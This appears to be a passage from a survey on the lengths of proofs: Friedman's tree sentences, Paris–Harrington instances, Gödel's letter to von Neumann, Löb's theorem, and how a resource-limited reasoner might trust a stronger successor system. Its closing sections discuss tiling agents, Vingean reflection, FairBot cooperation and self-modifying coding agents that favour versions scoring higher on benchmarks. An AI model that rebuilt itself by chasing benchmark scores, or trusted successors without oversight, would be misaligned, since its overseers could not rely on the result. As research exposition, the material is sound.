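For k = 0, the tree T_1 is a single vertex and embeds in every tree, so n = 2 is enough. For k = 1, n = 3 is enough. For k = 2, a sequence can start with V and continue with chains of 4, 3, 2 and 1 vertices, and none of these five trees embeds in a later one. No sequence of six trees avoids an embedding, so n = 6. For larger k, the required n grows explosively, because later trees may have more vertices and forgoing one large shape can allow a great many others.

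Now fix k = 10:

There is an n such that, if T_1, ..., T_n are finite trees and each T_i has at most i + 10 vertices, then some tree embeds in a later one.

For any given n, a computer can list all the sequences and check them, so this is a Σ1 sentence, and PA proves it. But the number of symbols in any PA proof of it is at least the tower of height 1,000. The usual reference for this sentence and its bound is Craig Smoryński's *The varieties of arboreal experience* (1982).

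### The short proof

Friedman (1998), in *length of proofs*, describes the short proof, which establishes Kruskal's theorem, derives the finite form, and then substitutes the number. Every step can be carried out in second-order arithmetic.

*Nichtbeweisbarkeit von gewissen kombinatorischen Eigenschaften endlicher Bäume* (Simpson 1985) presents Crispin Nash-Williams's proof of Kruskal's theorem. Call an infinite sequence of trees bad if no tree in it embeds in a later one, and suppose one exists. Choose T_1 with as few vertices as possible among the trees that begin a bad sequence. Then choose T_2 as small as possible among the trees that can follow T_1 in a bad sequence, and so on. Removing the root of each T_i leaves a finite list of smaller trees, its branches.

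No bad sequence consists entirely of branches of the T_i. If there were one, and its first branch came from T_k, we could put the trees before T_k in front of it. This would give a bad sequence with a smaller tree in place of T_k, which contradicts the choice of the T_i. A lemma of Graham Higman's extends this result from single branches to finite lists of them, so there are i < j such that the branches of T_i embed in different branches of T_j. Sending root to root then gives an embedding of T_i in T_j, which contradicts the assumption that the original sequence is bad.

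Choosing T_1 requires knowing which trees begin a bad infinite sequence, and the definition of this set of trees quantifies over infinite sequences. Full second-order comprehension allows such definitions, but the comprehension principle of ACA_0 does not.

The finite form follows from Kruskal's theorem by contradiction. Suppose that for k = 10 no n works. Then there are arbitrarily long finite sequences of trees that respect the size limits and in which no tree embeds in a later one. Only finitely many trees are possible at each position, so some first tree begins arbitrarily long such sequences, some pair starting with that tree also does, and so on. This produces an infinite sequence in which no tree embeds in a later one, which Kruskal's theorem rules out.

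### Why every weaker proof is long

Friedman worked out the lower bound in detail for a variant in which each vertex has a label from 1 to 6, embeddings preserve labels, and T_i has at most i vertices. *271:Clarification of Smith Article* (Friedman 2006) considers proofs of this sentence in a theory B, which consists of ACA_0 and induction along arbitrary well-orderings for a large class of formulas. B is much stronger than PA and contains it, so the bound applies to PA too.

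The argument uses ordinal notations, which are finite expressions for positions in an ordering that has no infinite descending sequence.

1. Suppose a proof in B of a Σ1 sentence has code number x. The known analysis of B gives a descending sequence of p ordinal notations such that the sentence has a witness of at most p. The i-th notation has size at most 2^(1000x) + i.

2. Trees with the labels 1 and 2 can represent these notations in such a way that no tree from a descending sequence embeds in a later one. This gives p trees without an embedding, but the early ones are too large, because the i-th tree may have only i vertices.

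3. Friedman therefore puts other trees in front. Using the remaining labels as well, he constructs a sequence as long as the tower of height 1,008 in which T_i has at most i vertices. No tree in it embeds in a later one or in any of the trees from step 2. After this sequence, the limit on size is already above the tower of height 1,008.

4. If x is at most the tower of height 1,006, then 2^(1000x) is below the tower of height 1,008, and the trees from step 2 fit. The two sequences together contain more than p trees and no embedding. Now let x be the code of a proof of the tree sentence itself. By step 1, that sentence has a witness of at most p, so any p trees within the limits include an embedding. This is a contradiction.

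So x exceeds the tower of height 1,006, and Friedman concludes that the proof has at least as many symbols as the tower of height 1,000. He notes in his 1998 posting that the bound is so large that details such as the treatment of abbreviations don't matter. A different formalization might change the height from 1,000 to 998 or so.

Rick Smith had published this result of Friedman's in 1985, and the 2006 posting corrects some slips in the printed argument. Two days later Friedman (2006), in *272:Sigma01/optimal*, sketched a proof that three labels are enough for the same bound. With two labels the sentence is trivial. The longest sequence without an embedding then has three trees: a vertex labelled 1, a chain of two vertices labelled 2, and a single vertex labelled 2. (The posting overlooks this sequence and gives the maximum as two.)

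The length of the longest such sequence with labels from 1 to k is usually written TREE(k). In a follow-up, Friedman (2006) compared the proofs of "TREE(3) exists" in several theories. He estimated that the shortest proof in a theory slightly stronger than B has at most about a trillion symbols. In ATR, which is weaker than B, every proof has more symbols than the running time of any program that B can prove to halt by a proof no longer than the tower of height 1,000. These results are sketches in mailing-list postings, and the trillion is a rough guess, but it could be wrong by a factor of a googolplex without affecting the comparison.

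According to Friedman's *273:Sigma01/optimal/size* (2006), TREE(k) eventually exceeds every function that B proves total. Since B proves the Σ1 reflection principle for PA, Freund's argument applies with T = PA and S = B, so the size of the shortest PA proof of "TREE(k) exists" also outgrows every function that B proves total. The proof size grows far faster than the Ackermann-type growth in Boolos's example, but a computable function still bounds it, as for any explicit list.

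### Instances of the Paris–Harrington principle

Friedman also has an example for fragments of PA. Let n(k) be the greatest length of a string x_1 x_2 x_3 ... over k letters in which no block x_i ... x_2i appears, in order but possibly with gaps, within a later block x_j ... x_2j. For example, n(2) = 11, and 12221111111 is a string of that length. According to the 1998 posting, every proof that n(4) exists in the fragment with induction only for Σ1 formulas is at least as long as the tower of height 1,000. Adding induction for Σ2 formulas gives a short proof.

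Freund studied the same effect for the Paris–Harrington principle, the strengthened form of Ramsey's theorem that already served to bound numbers of steps. Call a finite set of numbers large if it has at least as many elements as its smallest element. For example, {3, 7, 20} is large and {4, 7, 20} is not. The principle states:

For all c, m and n there is an N such that, for every colouring of the n-element subsets of {0, ..., N − 1} with c colours, there is a large set with at least m elements whose n-element subsets all have the same colour.

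Without the word "large", this is the ordinary finite Ramsey theorem, which PA proves. Substituting particular numbers for c, m and n in the strengthened principle always gives a true Σ1 sentence.

Freund takes m = n + 1 and asks how much induction a reasonable proof of the instance needs. Here IΣ_k is the fragment with induction up to grade k, and F is the function from Freund and Pakhomov's work that outgrows every function PA proves total.

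| Fragment | Number of colours | Proofs of the instance for n-element subsets |
|---|---|---|
| IΣ_{n−1} | any fixed number | a primitive recursive function constructs them |
| IΣ_{n−2} | 10^(35(n−2)²) | code number at least F(n − 3), for large n |
| IΣ_{n−3} | 8 | code number at least F(n − 4), for large n |

With enough colours, weakening induction by one level therefore turns manageable proofs into proofs whose length grows faster than any function that PA proves total. Freund left open whether the bound for IΣ_{n−2} holds with a fixed number of colours.

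The witness-size argument handles one theory T at a time, but in these results the fragment changes with n. Freund accommodates the changing fragment by defining a *slow proof* in PA as a pair consisting of a proof in IΣ_{n+1} and the number F(n), so a proof that uses induction for formulas of high complexity counts as very large. He shows that the smallest witnesses outgrow the functions that the corresponding reflection principle makes provably total. If IΣ_n had a short proof of the relevant instance, pairing it with F(n − 1) would give a slow proof that is too small.

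These instances do not have long proofs in full PA. The witnesses grow roughly like F, and any theory that proves Σ1 reflection for PA also proves F total, so the argument does not apply. Krajíček's linear bound on the number of steps supports the same conclusion. Long proofs in PA itself require faster growth, such as that of the tree sentences.

Freund also argues that IΣ_{n−2} has proofs of these instances but no natural ones, of the kind people could find. If a sequence of proofs follows one intelligible idea, elementary means should be enough to verify that the idea works for every n. Elementary means cannot establish that very fast-growing functions are total, so the proofs in such a sequence cannot grow that fast. The argument is plausible but informal, since nobody has a precise definition of a natural proof.

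Freund's results hold only for sufficiently large n, and he concedes that n may have to be too large for the results to matter in practice. Friedman's bound concerns a specific sentence and number, but it depends more on details that are hard to verify in full.

### How natural are these statements?

Simpson reports the complaint that Gödel's unprovable sentences are somewhat artificial because they encode logical syntax. He takes it seriously, since it was conceivable that all mathematically meaningful theorems of finite combinatorics were provable. The complaint doesn't apply to the sentences about trees and colourings, which aren't about proofs or consistency. Mathematicians also proved Kruskal's theorem for its own sake. The short proof of Friedman's sentence is the textbook proof of that theorem, whereas we learn nothing about φ from the short proof of "PA is consistent, or φ".

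The conditions on size are harder to defend. Simpson admits that limiting the number of vertices makes the finite statement somewhat more complicated than the infinite one, though he thinks it keeps a certain elegance. The requirement that a set be "large" is a similar addition. Someone interested in trees would have little reason to ask about i + 10 vertices in particular, and would need the long proof only if they refused to use infinite sequences. In 1998 Friedman called a closer connection with normal mathematics his "highest priority". Though he had not carried out the work, he was also "morally certain" that similar statements have short proofs from large cardinal axioms but none in ZFC shorter than the tower of height 1,000.

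These examples seem to conflict with Pudlák's remark, also from 1998, that lower bounds were known only for artificial statements or very weak systems. Smith's chapter had been in print for thirteen years, and B is not a weak system. Perhaps Pudlák counted the tree sentences as artificial. He was hoping for results about a different kind of theorem, such as a proof that the four-colour theorem, whose known proofs are all long, has no short proof in a theory like ZF. He also compares the situation with weak fragments of arithmetic, where the only Π1 sentences logicians could show to be unprovable came from self-referential constructions.

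The witness-size argument does not apply to the four-colour theorem, which states that no map needs five colours. This is a Π1 sentence, so it has no witness whose size could force a proof to be long. Later work has reduced six labels to three and related the length of Paris–Harrington proofs to the level of induction, but both results concern Σ1 sentences with enormous witnesses. When Pudlák returned to Π1 sentences in 2016, his basic examples were still the finite consistency statements.

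## What a reasoner with limited resources gains from trusting a stronger system

Suppose a reasoner, either a person or a program, works in a theory T and can check proofs of at most N symbols. Its successor, perhaps a more capable reasoner, works in a stronger theory T′ that contains T and proves Con(T). The successor reports φ, which is also a theorem of T. By the speedup theorems, φ may have a short proof in T′ even though every proof of it in T has more than N symbols. In that case, if the reasoner accepts the report, it learns a theorem of its own theory that it could not have proved itself.

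Since T proves φ anyway, relying on the shorter proof in T′ seems worthwhile. This assumes that the reasoner's questions are among those with a large speedup, that the successor can find the short proofs, and that the reasoner has good grounds for believing what T′ proves.

### Questions with a large speedup

For every sufficiently large budget of N symbols, there is a theorem of T that the reasoner cannot prove within the budget but the successor can prove easily. Finite consistency statements are examples. Every proof of Con_T(m) in T has at least m^ε symbols, while T′ has a proof with order log m symbols. If m is N^(2/ε), every proof in T has at least N² symbols, and the proof in T′ has order log N.

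However, the speedup theorems guarantee only that such sentences exist. A reasoner who wants to know whether a particular equation has a solution can't infer from these theorems that T′ will help.

Carl's result about unneeded axioms implies that no program can tell in general which of the successor's reports are theorems of T, so the reasoner cannot protect itself by checking case by case whether T also proves a report. If it accepts reports because T′ proves them, it will accept theorems that T cannot prove along with theorems of T that have shorter proofs in T′.

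Finite consistency comes up more naturally for programs that reason about each other's proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studies programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch's program FairBot_k reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

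Suppose a third program has to predict how FairBot_k will treat DefectBot, a program that always defects. If T is consistent, FairBot_k defects, because T proves that DefectBot defects and so cannot also prove that it cooperates. This argument takes order log k symbols in T + Con(T). A proof in T alone that FairBot_k defects must rule out every proof of at most k characters that DefectBot cooperates. A contradiction in T with slightly fewer than k characters would yield such a proof of cooperation, so the proof in T must rule out those contradictions too. By the lower bound for finite consistency, that takes at least k^δ symbols for some fixed δ > 0. The stronger system therefore gives an exponential speedup on a question that a program in Critch's setting might well have to answer, though this consequence isn't one of his results.

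### Gödel's letter and the search for proofs

A short proof is useful only if someone can find it. Gödel (1956) raised this problem in a letter to von Neumann. He considered a machine that decides, for every formula F of first-order logic and every number n, whether F has a proof of n symbols. Let t(n) be the largest number of steps the machine needs for any F. Gödel asked how fast t(n) grows for the best possible machine, and he stated without proof that t(n) is at least k·n for some constant k.

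If a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of length n in about k·n steps, or even k·n², the consequences would be "of the greatest importance". One could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, thinking further about the problem would be pointless. Machines could then do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except setting up the axioms.

Gödel thought this was entirely possible. Trial and error takes a number of steps exponential in n, so the machine would have to reduce that number to roughly its logarithm, or the square of its logarithm. He pointed out that such reductions occur elsewhere. For example, the law of quadratic reciprocity lets one find out whether a number is a square modulo a given prime without trying all the candidates. He also wondered about testing whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena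 found a polynomial-time method for this in 2002.

According to Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (2010), Gödel's letter came to light only around 1989, and its question can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. In Gödel's version, the solutions to be found are proofs.

Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved Gödel's claim that no ordinary (deterministic) Turing machine can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols in time that grows more slowly than n. Buss also proved Stephen Cook's conjecture that nondeterministic machines, which may guess and need only one successful guess, still need time that grows at least as fast as n/log n.

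The proof uses self-reference. Suppose a machine M could answer the question within δn steps for all large n, where δ is a small constant. Buss constructs a formula F that states, in effect, that M does not accept F within δn steps. If F is true, a record of M's run yields a proof of F with at most n symbols, so M should have accepted F. If F is false, M has accepted F, so F has a proof and must be true.

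The hard part is fitting the record of the run into n symbols, since recording the whole tape at every step would take order n². Buss divides the tape into blocks of order log n symbols and records the situation only at intervals of about as many steps. During each interval, each of the machine's heads stays within two neighbouring blocks. In a comment on the blog post *The Gödel Letter*, he suggested that Gödel's own proof may have been similar, since both presumably adapt the argument for undecidability.

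These bounds leave a wide gap between linear and exponential time. Buss also proved that the problem is NP-complete, even for propositional logic. So a polynomial-time method for it exists exactly if P = NP, which nobody has settled.

In his 2021 talk, Buss argued against Gödel's optimism. He assumes that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for humans and machines, even when they work together, and that some of this difficulty lies in deciding whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols, where n is not excessively large. He concludes that no machine can reliably answer such questions in k·n or k·n² steps with a constant k of reasonable size. The argument is plausible, but its first premise generalizes from experience so far. The conclusion also rules out only a program that reliably answers all such questions, so a program could still be very good at the ones people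 actually ask.

A short proof in T′ may be as hard for the successor to find as a long one in T. There are more than 10^90 binary strings of 300 symbols, so blind search becomes infeasible long before a proof reaches the length of a paragraph. Finite consistency statements avoid this problem because their short proofs all follow one template. In the more typical case of Boolos's inference, automatic provers found a short proof only after people had supplied the right definitions.

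Gödel's exception for the axioms is also large. If the machine finds no proof of n symbols in T, there may still be a much shorter proof in T + Con(T), as his 1936 note suggests. A failed search up to n is therefore a reason to stop thinking about the problem only if no acceptable new axiom would help. Gödel doesn't make this connection in the letter.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose the successor has found a proof of φ in T′ and gives it to the reasoner. The reasoner checks the proof and learns that T′ proves φ. To conclude φ, the reasoner also needs the implication "if T′ proves φ, then φ", which is a reflection principle for T′.

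T cannot prove all these implications. If φ is 0 = 1, the implication is equivalent to Con(T′), the statement that T′ is consistent. T′ contains T, so Con(T′) implies Con(T), which T does not prove.

One might hope that T could at least prove the implications for T's own proofs in the less contentious cases. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do so only where they are of no use:

If T proves Pr_T(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

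Löb's theorem follows quickly from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves Pr_T(φ) → φ. Then T + ¬φ proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when T + ¬φ is consistent, and this equivalence is elementary enough to prove in T. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false but nobody knows it. It still seems safe to claim that *if* T proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if T could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem T would prove the hypothesis, which is false.

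The lower bound for finite consistency suggests a version of Löb's theorem for proof lengths. Let U be T + ¬φ, and suppose T proves Pr_T(φ) → φ with k symbols. Then U proves Con(U) with not many more symbols, and each Con_U(n) with on the order of log n symbols beyond that. Once n exceeds a certain power of k, the proof of Con_U(n) is shorter than the lower bound allows for a consistent theory. Friedman and Pudlák's argument then produces a contradiction in U with fewer than n symbols, which gives a proof of φ in T whose size is polynomial in k and the length of φ.

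A reasoner gains little by proving in T that its own proofs of φ are trustworthy, because it could have proved φ itself with at most polynomially more symbols. Finding the smallest bound that works is an open problem posed by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI safety*. Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants, even for one standard system, would let us use Löb's theorem to limit how long a proof needs to be, as well as to show that one exists.

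### Accepting that the stronger theory is consistent

If T cannot prove the reflection principle for T′, the reasoner has to assume something. How much depends on the kind of question. Many natural questions are Π1, for instance whether a program runs forever or whether an equation has no solution in natural numbers. For these, Con(T′) is enough:

1. Suppose that T′ proves φ, where φ states that every number has some checkable property, and suppose that φ is false.

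2. Then some number lacks the property. A finite calculation shows this, and T′ can reproduce the calculation, so T′ proves ¬φ.

3. T′ therefore proves both φ and ¬φ, and Con(T′) is false.

If T′ is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true. A reasoner who believes T′ is consistent can therefore accept these theorems without believing that the axioms of T′ are true or that the infinite sets they describe exist.

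This argument can be formalized in T, so T + Con(T′) proves every Π1 theorem of T′. If a Π1 sentence φ has a proof of m symbols in T′, and a computer can recognize the axioms of T′ quickly, then T can verify that proof using a number of symbols polynomial in m. Adding Con(T′) then yields φ. T + Con(T′) therefore has all the speedup that T′ has for Π1 sentences, up to a polynomial.

Accepting Con(T′) adds an axiom to T. This axiom shortens the proofs, and the successor finds them. Con(T′) is a Π1 sentence that T′ does not prove, so by trusting its successor the reasoner accepts something the successor cannot prove.

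Trusting T′ is risky because Con(T′) may be false. If it is, T can prove this by checking a contradiction in T′, so T + Con(T′) is also inconsistent. How serious the risk is depends on T′. Someone who believes that the axioms of T are true has every reason to believe that T + Con(T) is consistent. If T′ is set theory with a very large cardinal, the evidence for Con(T′) is mostly experience with the axiom and some understanding of what it describes. A program that believes only what it has proved in T has no such evidence.

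If the proofs are correct, the risk of accepting a false Π1 theorem from T′ does not accumulate as more are accepted. Any false Π1 theorem would mean that T′ is inconsistent, so the probability that at least one of a thousand reported theorems is false is no greater than the probability that T′ is inconsistent.

A reasoner with limited resources could assume something weaker than Con(T′). Suppose that T′ has no proof of a contradiction with at most M symbols, and that the successor's proof of φ has m symbols. If a counterexample to φ could be verified in T′ with noticeably fewer than M − m symbols, joining the two proofs would prove a contradiction in at most M symbols, which we assumed is impossible. So φ has no counterexample that can be verified within roughly M − m symbols. For practical purposes, this may be as good as the truth of φ.

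Limited trust in T′ requires only the finite consistency statement Con_{T′}(M), which T can often prove in principle. But if Pudlák's conjecture is right, the size of these proofs has no polynomial bound when T′ proves Con(T). There is a polynomial bound when T is PA and T′ is PA plus slow consistency, so PA can establish limited trust in that successor with proofs of moderate size, although even a polynomial-size proof may have more than N symbols.

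The sentences about trees are Σ1, and their witnesses are far too large for the successor to provide. To accept these sentences because T′ proves them, the reasoner needs a reflection principle, the axiom that every Σ1 theorem of T′ is true. This is stronger than assuming that T′ is consistent, since a consistent theory such as PA + ¬Con(PA) can prove false Σ1 sentences.

### Trusting one's own theory

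A reasoner can get a large speedup without trusting a stronger system. Every proof of Con_T(f(n)) in T has at least f(n)^δ symbols, but T can prove with on the order of log n symbols that it proves Con_T(f(n)). The reasoner can replace the long proof with this short one and a single step of reflection, which infers a sentence from "T proves this sentence".

The reasoner can allow this step by adopting Pr_T(φ) → φ as an axiom for every Π1 sentence φ. By the argument above, with T in place of T′, this is equivalent to adding Con(T). The reasoner gains new theorems and super-recursive speedup.

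A more cautious way is to adopt a rule that allows one to write down φ whenever T proves Pr_T(φ). If every Σ1 theorem of T is true, this rule adds no theorems. Pr_T(φ) is a Σ1 sentence, so if T proves it, a proof of φ in T exists. Saitou and Noguchi discuss this property (if T proves Pr_T(φ), then T proves φ) as Kreisel's condition.

T with this rule still proves Con_T(f(n)) using on the order of log n symbols, so the rule gives speedup by every function that T proves total. But the rule adds no new theorems and a computer can check its uses, so a computable function bounds the speedup, as it does for conservative extensions.

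By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove that the rule is safe in general, but a reasoner can still follow it. Mathematicians do something similar when they show that a routine calculation would prove a result, then use the result without doing the calculation. The reasoner does have to believe that T proves no false Σ1 sentences, which is a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it proves 0 = 1, so applying the rule to that theory immediately gives 0 = 1.

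### A successor with the same axioms and a faster computer

Now suppose the successor also works in T but has much more computing power. The shortest proof of each theorem is the same for both, so no speedup theorem applies. The successor's only advantage is that it can search through longer proofs. If it searches blindly through binary texts, being a million times faster lets it find proofs about 20 symbols longer. With the quadratic method Gödel imagined, it could find proofs a thousand times as long.

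As long as these proofs have at most N symbols, the reasoner can check them and needs neither trust nor new axioms. The computation needed to check a proof grows at most polynomially with its length for any reasonable notion of proof, and Critch expects it to be roughly proportional to the length in a well-designed prover. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests organizing self-improving systems this way, so that every modification must come with a proof.

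For a proof of L symbols, with L larger than N, the reasoner might try to show in advance that proofs of this length are reliable. In T this takes almost as much work as reading them. The reasoner must at least prove Con_T(L), which takes L^ε symbols, or order L/(log L)² in the calculus of Pudlák's sharper bound. In that calculus, a reasoner limited to N symbols can vouch only for proofs of up to order N(log N)² symbols.

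The PCP theorem of Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, which Pudlák mentions in his survey, shows that a reasoner can check a suitably encoded proof without reading all of it. Reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits is enough to detect with high probability whether the proof is faulty. But the successor still has to write out the whole proof, so this doesn't help when the proof's length is a tower of twos. The reasoner also gets only strong evidence that T proves φ, so it still needs reflection to conclude φ.

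### Tiling agents and Vingean reflection

Researchers who study self-modifying programs encountered Löb's theorem through a different problem. An agent is said to tile if it builds a successor, which builds another in turn. The problem of *tiling agents* is how the first agent can trust all the later ones to keep to its goals. If every agent reasons in the same theory, trust requires a proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. Löb's theorem blocks such a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

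The agent has to decide whether to build the successor before the successor's proofs exist, so checking each proof as it arrives doesn't solve this problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle" that a theory of trust must allow for a successor whose decisions the agent can't predict, so trust has to come from more abstract reasoning about the successor's properties.

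*Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers believed with good reason that it was trying to win, based on how it searched through possible games. In formal work, a successor system's actions appear only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action, if the successor proves that it is safe, then it is safe". This statement is a reflection principle for the successor's theory.

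Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this matters for AI because agents that can improve themselves might far surpass human intelligence. The first agent's reasoning about its later versions therefore has to be reliable even if they are much more intelligent than it is. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) includes this problem among the general difficulties facing an agent that is part of its environment and has to reason about itself using models small enough to fit inside that environment.

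An agent that works in Z_{i+1} can approve a successor that works in the weaker theory Z_i, since Z_{i+1} proves that the theorems of Z_i are true. Each generation can therefore prove fewer theorems than the one before. The speedup theorems imply that it also loses the short proofs of many theorems it can still prove. The claim about proof length is an inference from the logic, not a result taken from the work on tiling.

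### Bounded proofs of cooperation

Of these authors, Critch makes the most definite claims about proof length. He measures proofs in characters, allows abbreviations and binary numerals, and refers to Pudlák's survey for background. His main question is what happens when FairBot_k plays against a copy of itself. For large k, both copies cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked gave the right answer with a valid argument.

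The reason is a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about k, and let f be a computable function that grows quickly enough. If verifying a proof in T takes a number of characters proportional to its length, f only has to grow faster than log k. The theorem states:

If T proves that, for every k, p(k) holds whenever p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then there is a number K such that T proves p(k) for every k > K.

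In outline, the proof has three steps.

1. Self-reference supplies a formula ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Here g grows faster than log k but slowly enough compared with f.

2. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. T can verify this proof, and by combining the verification with ψ(k) it obtains a proof of p(k) with at most f(k) characters. The hypothesis of the theorem then gives p(k). So T has proved that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k), and this is equivalent to ψ(k).

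3. Step 2 is one fixed proof for all large k. Substituting a numeral for k gives a proof of ψ(k) with order log k characters, which is eventually less than g(k). So ψ(k) does have a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

For the two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each copy finds it and cooperates. The theorem requires only this implication, which is true because of how the programs are written, so they don't have to trust T.

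The short proof depends on substituting a numeral into a general theorem, which is also how T + Con(T) proves finite consistency statements briefly. But Critch's argument uses a single theory, so it doesn't show any speedup from a stronger one. It also doesn't establish how large k must be.

Levine lists calculating an explicit threshold for k as an open problem. This first requires showing, for a specific system T and coding, that T itself can prove that the functions in the argument eventually exceed one another as required. Meanwhile, researchers have formalized proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, with an automated procedure that writes the proofs for particular pairs of programs.

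### Trust without proof

Much recent work drops the requirement that an agent prove its successor's conclusions true. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. They take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, and study agents that maximize expected utility.

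Demski and colleagues prove that an agent which selects its entire policy in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its results depend only on its outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation makes all the decisions, leaving no later agent to trust. They also prove a theorem for agents that choose one action at a time, but it assumes that an agent's separate choices fit together well. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent then trusts itself only because it believes that its own decisions are good. The assumption plays much the same role as Con(T′) does for theorems. These results concern expected utility, not proof length.

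Levine describes another probabilistic approach, logical induction. A logical inductor assigns prices, which work like probabilities, to sentences not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as a slow process lists more theorems. The prices must be good enough that no polynomial-time trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits by betting against them. Such a reasoner could give Con(T′) a high probability without adopting it as an axiom. It would then accept the successor's Π1 theorems with at least roughly that confidence, because Con(T′) and a checked proof together imply each of them.

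Some researchers doubt that the Löbian obstacle needs solving first. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking collaborators* would rather assume that the learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level" while the part of the system below it becomes very powerful. This might make it easier to argue that the system will have the desired properties. The approach resembles having a fixed checker inspect a successor's proofs, which requires no new axioms but limits the reasoner to proofs the checker can handle.

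In practice, most coding agents that modify themselves don't use proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe systems that edit their own code and favour the versions that score higher on software-engineering benchmarks. These systems don't have to prove that their successors' theorems are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct them. But a higher score doesn't guarantee a better successor, and Wang and colleagues find that an agent's score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement.
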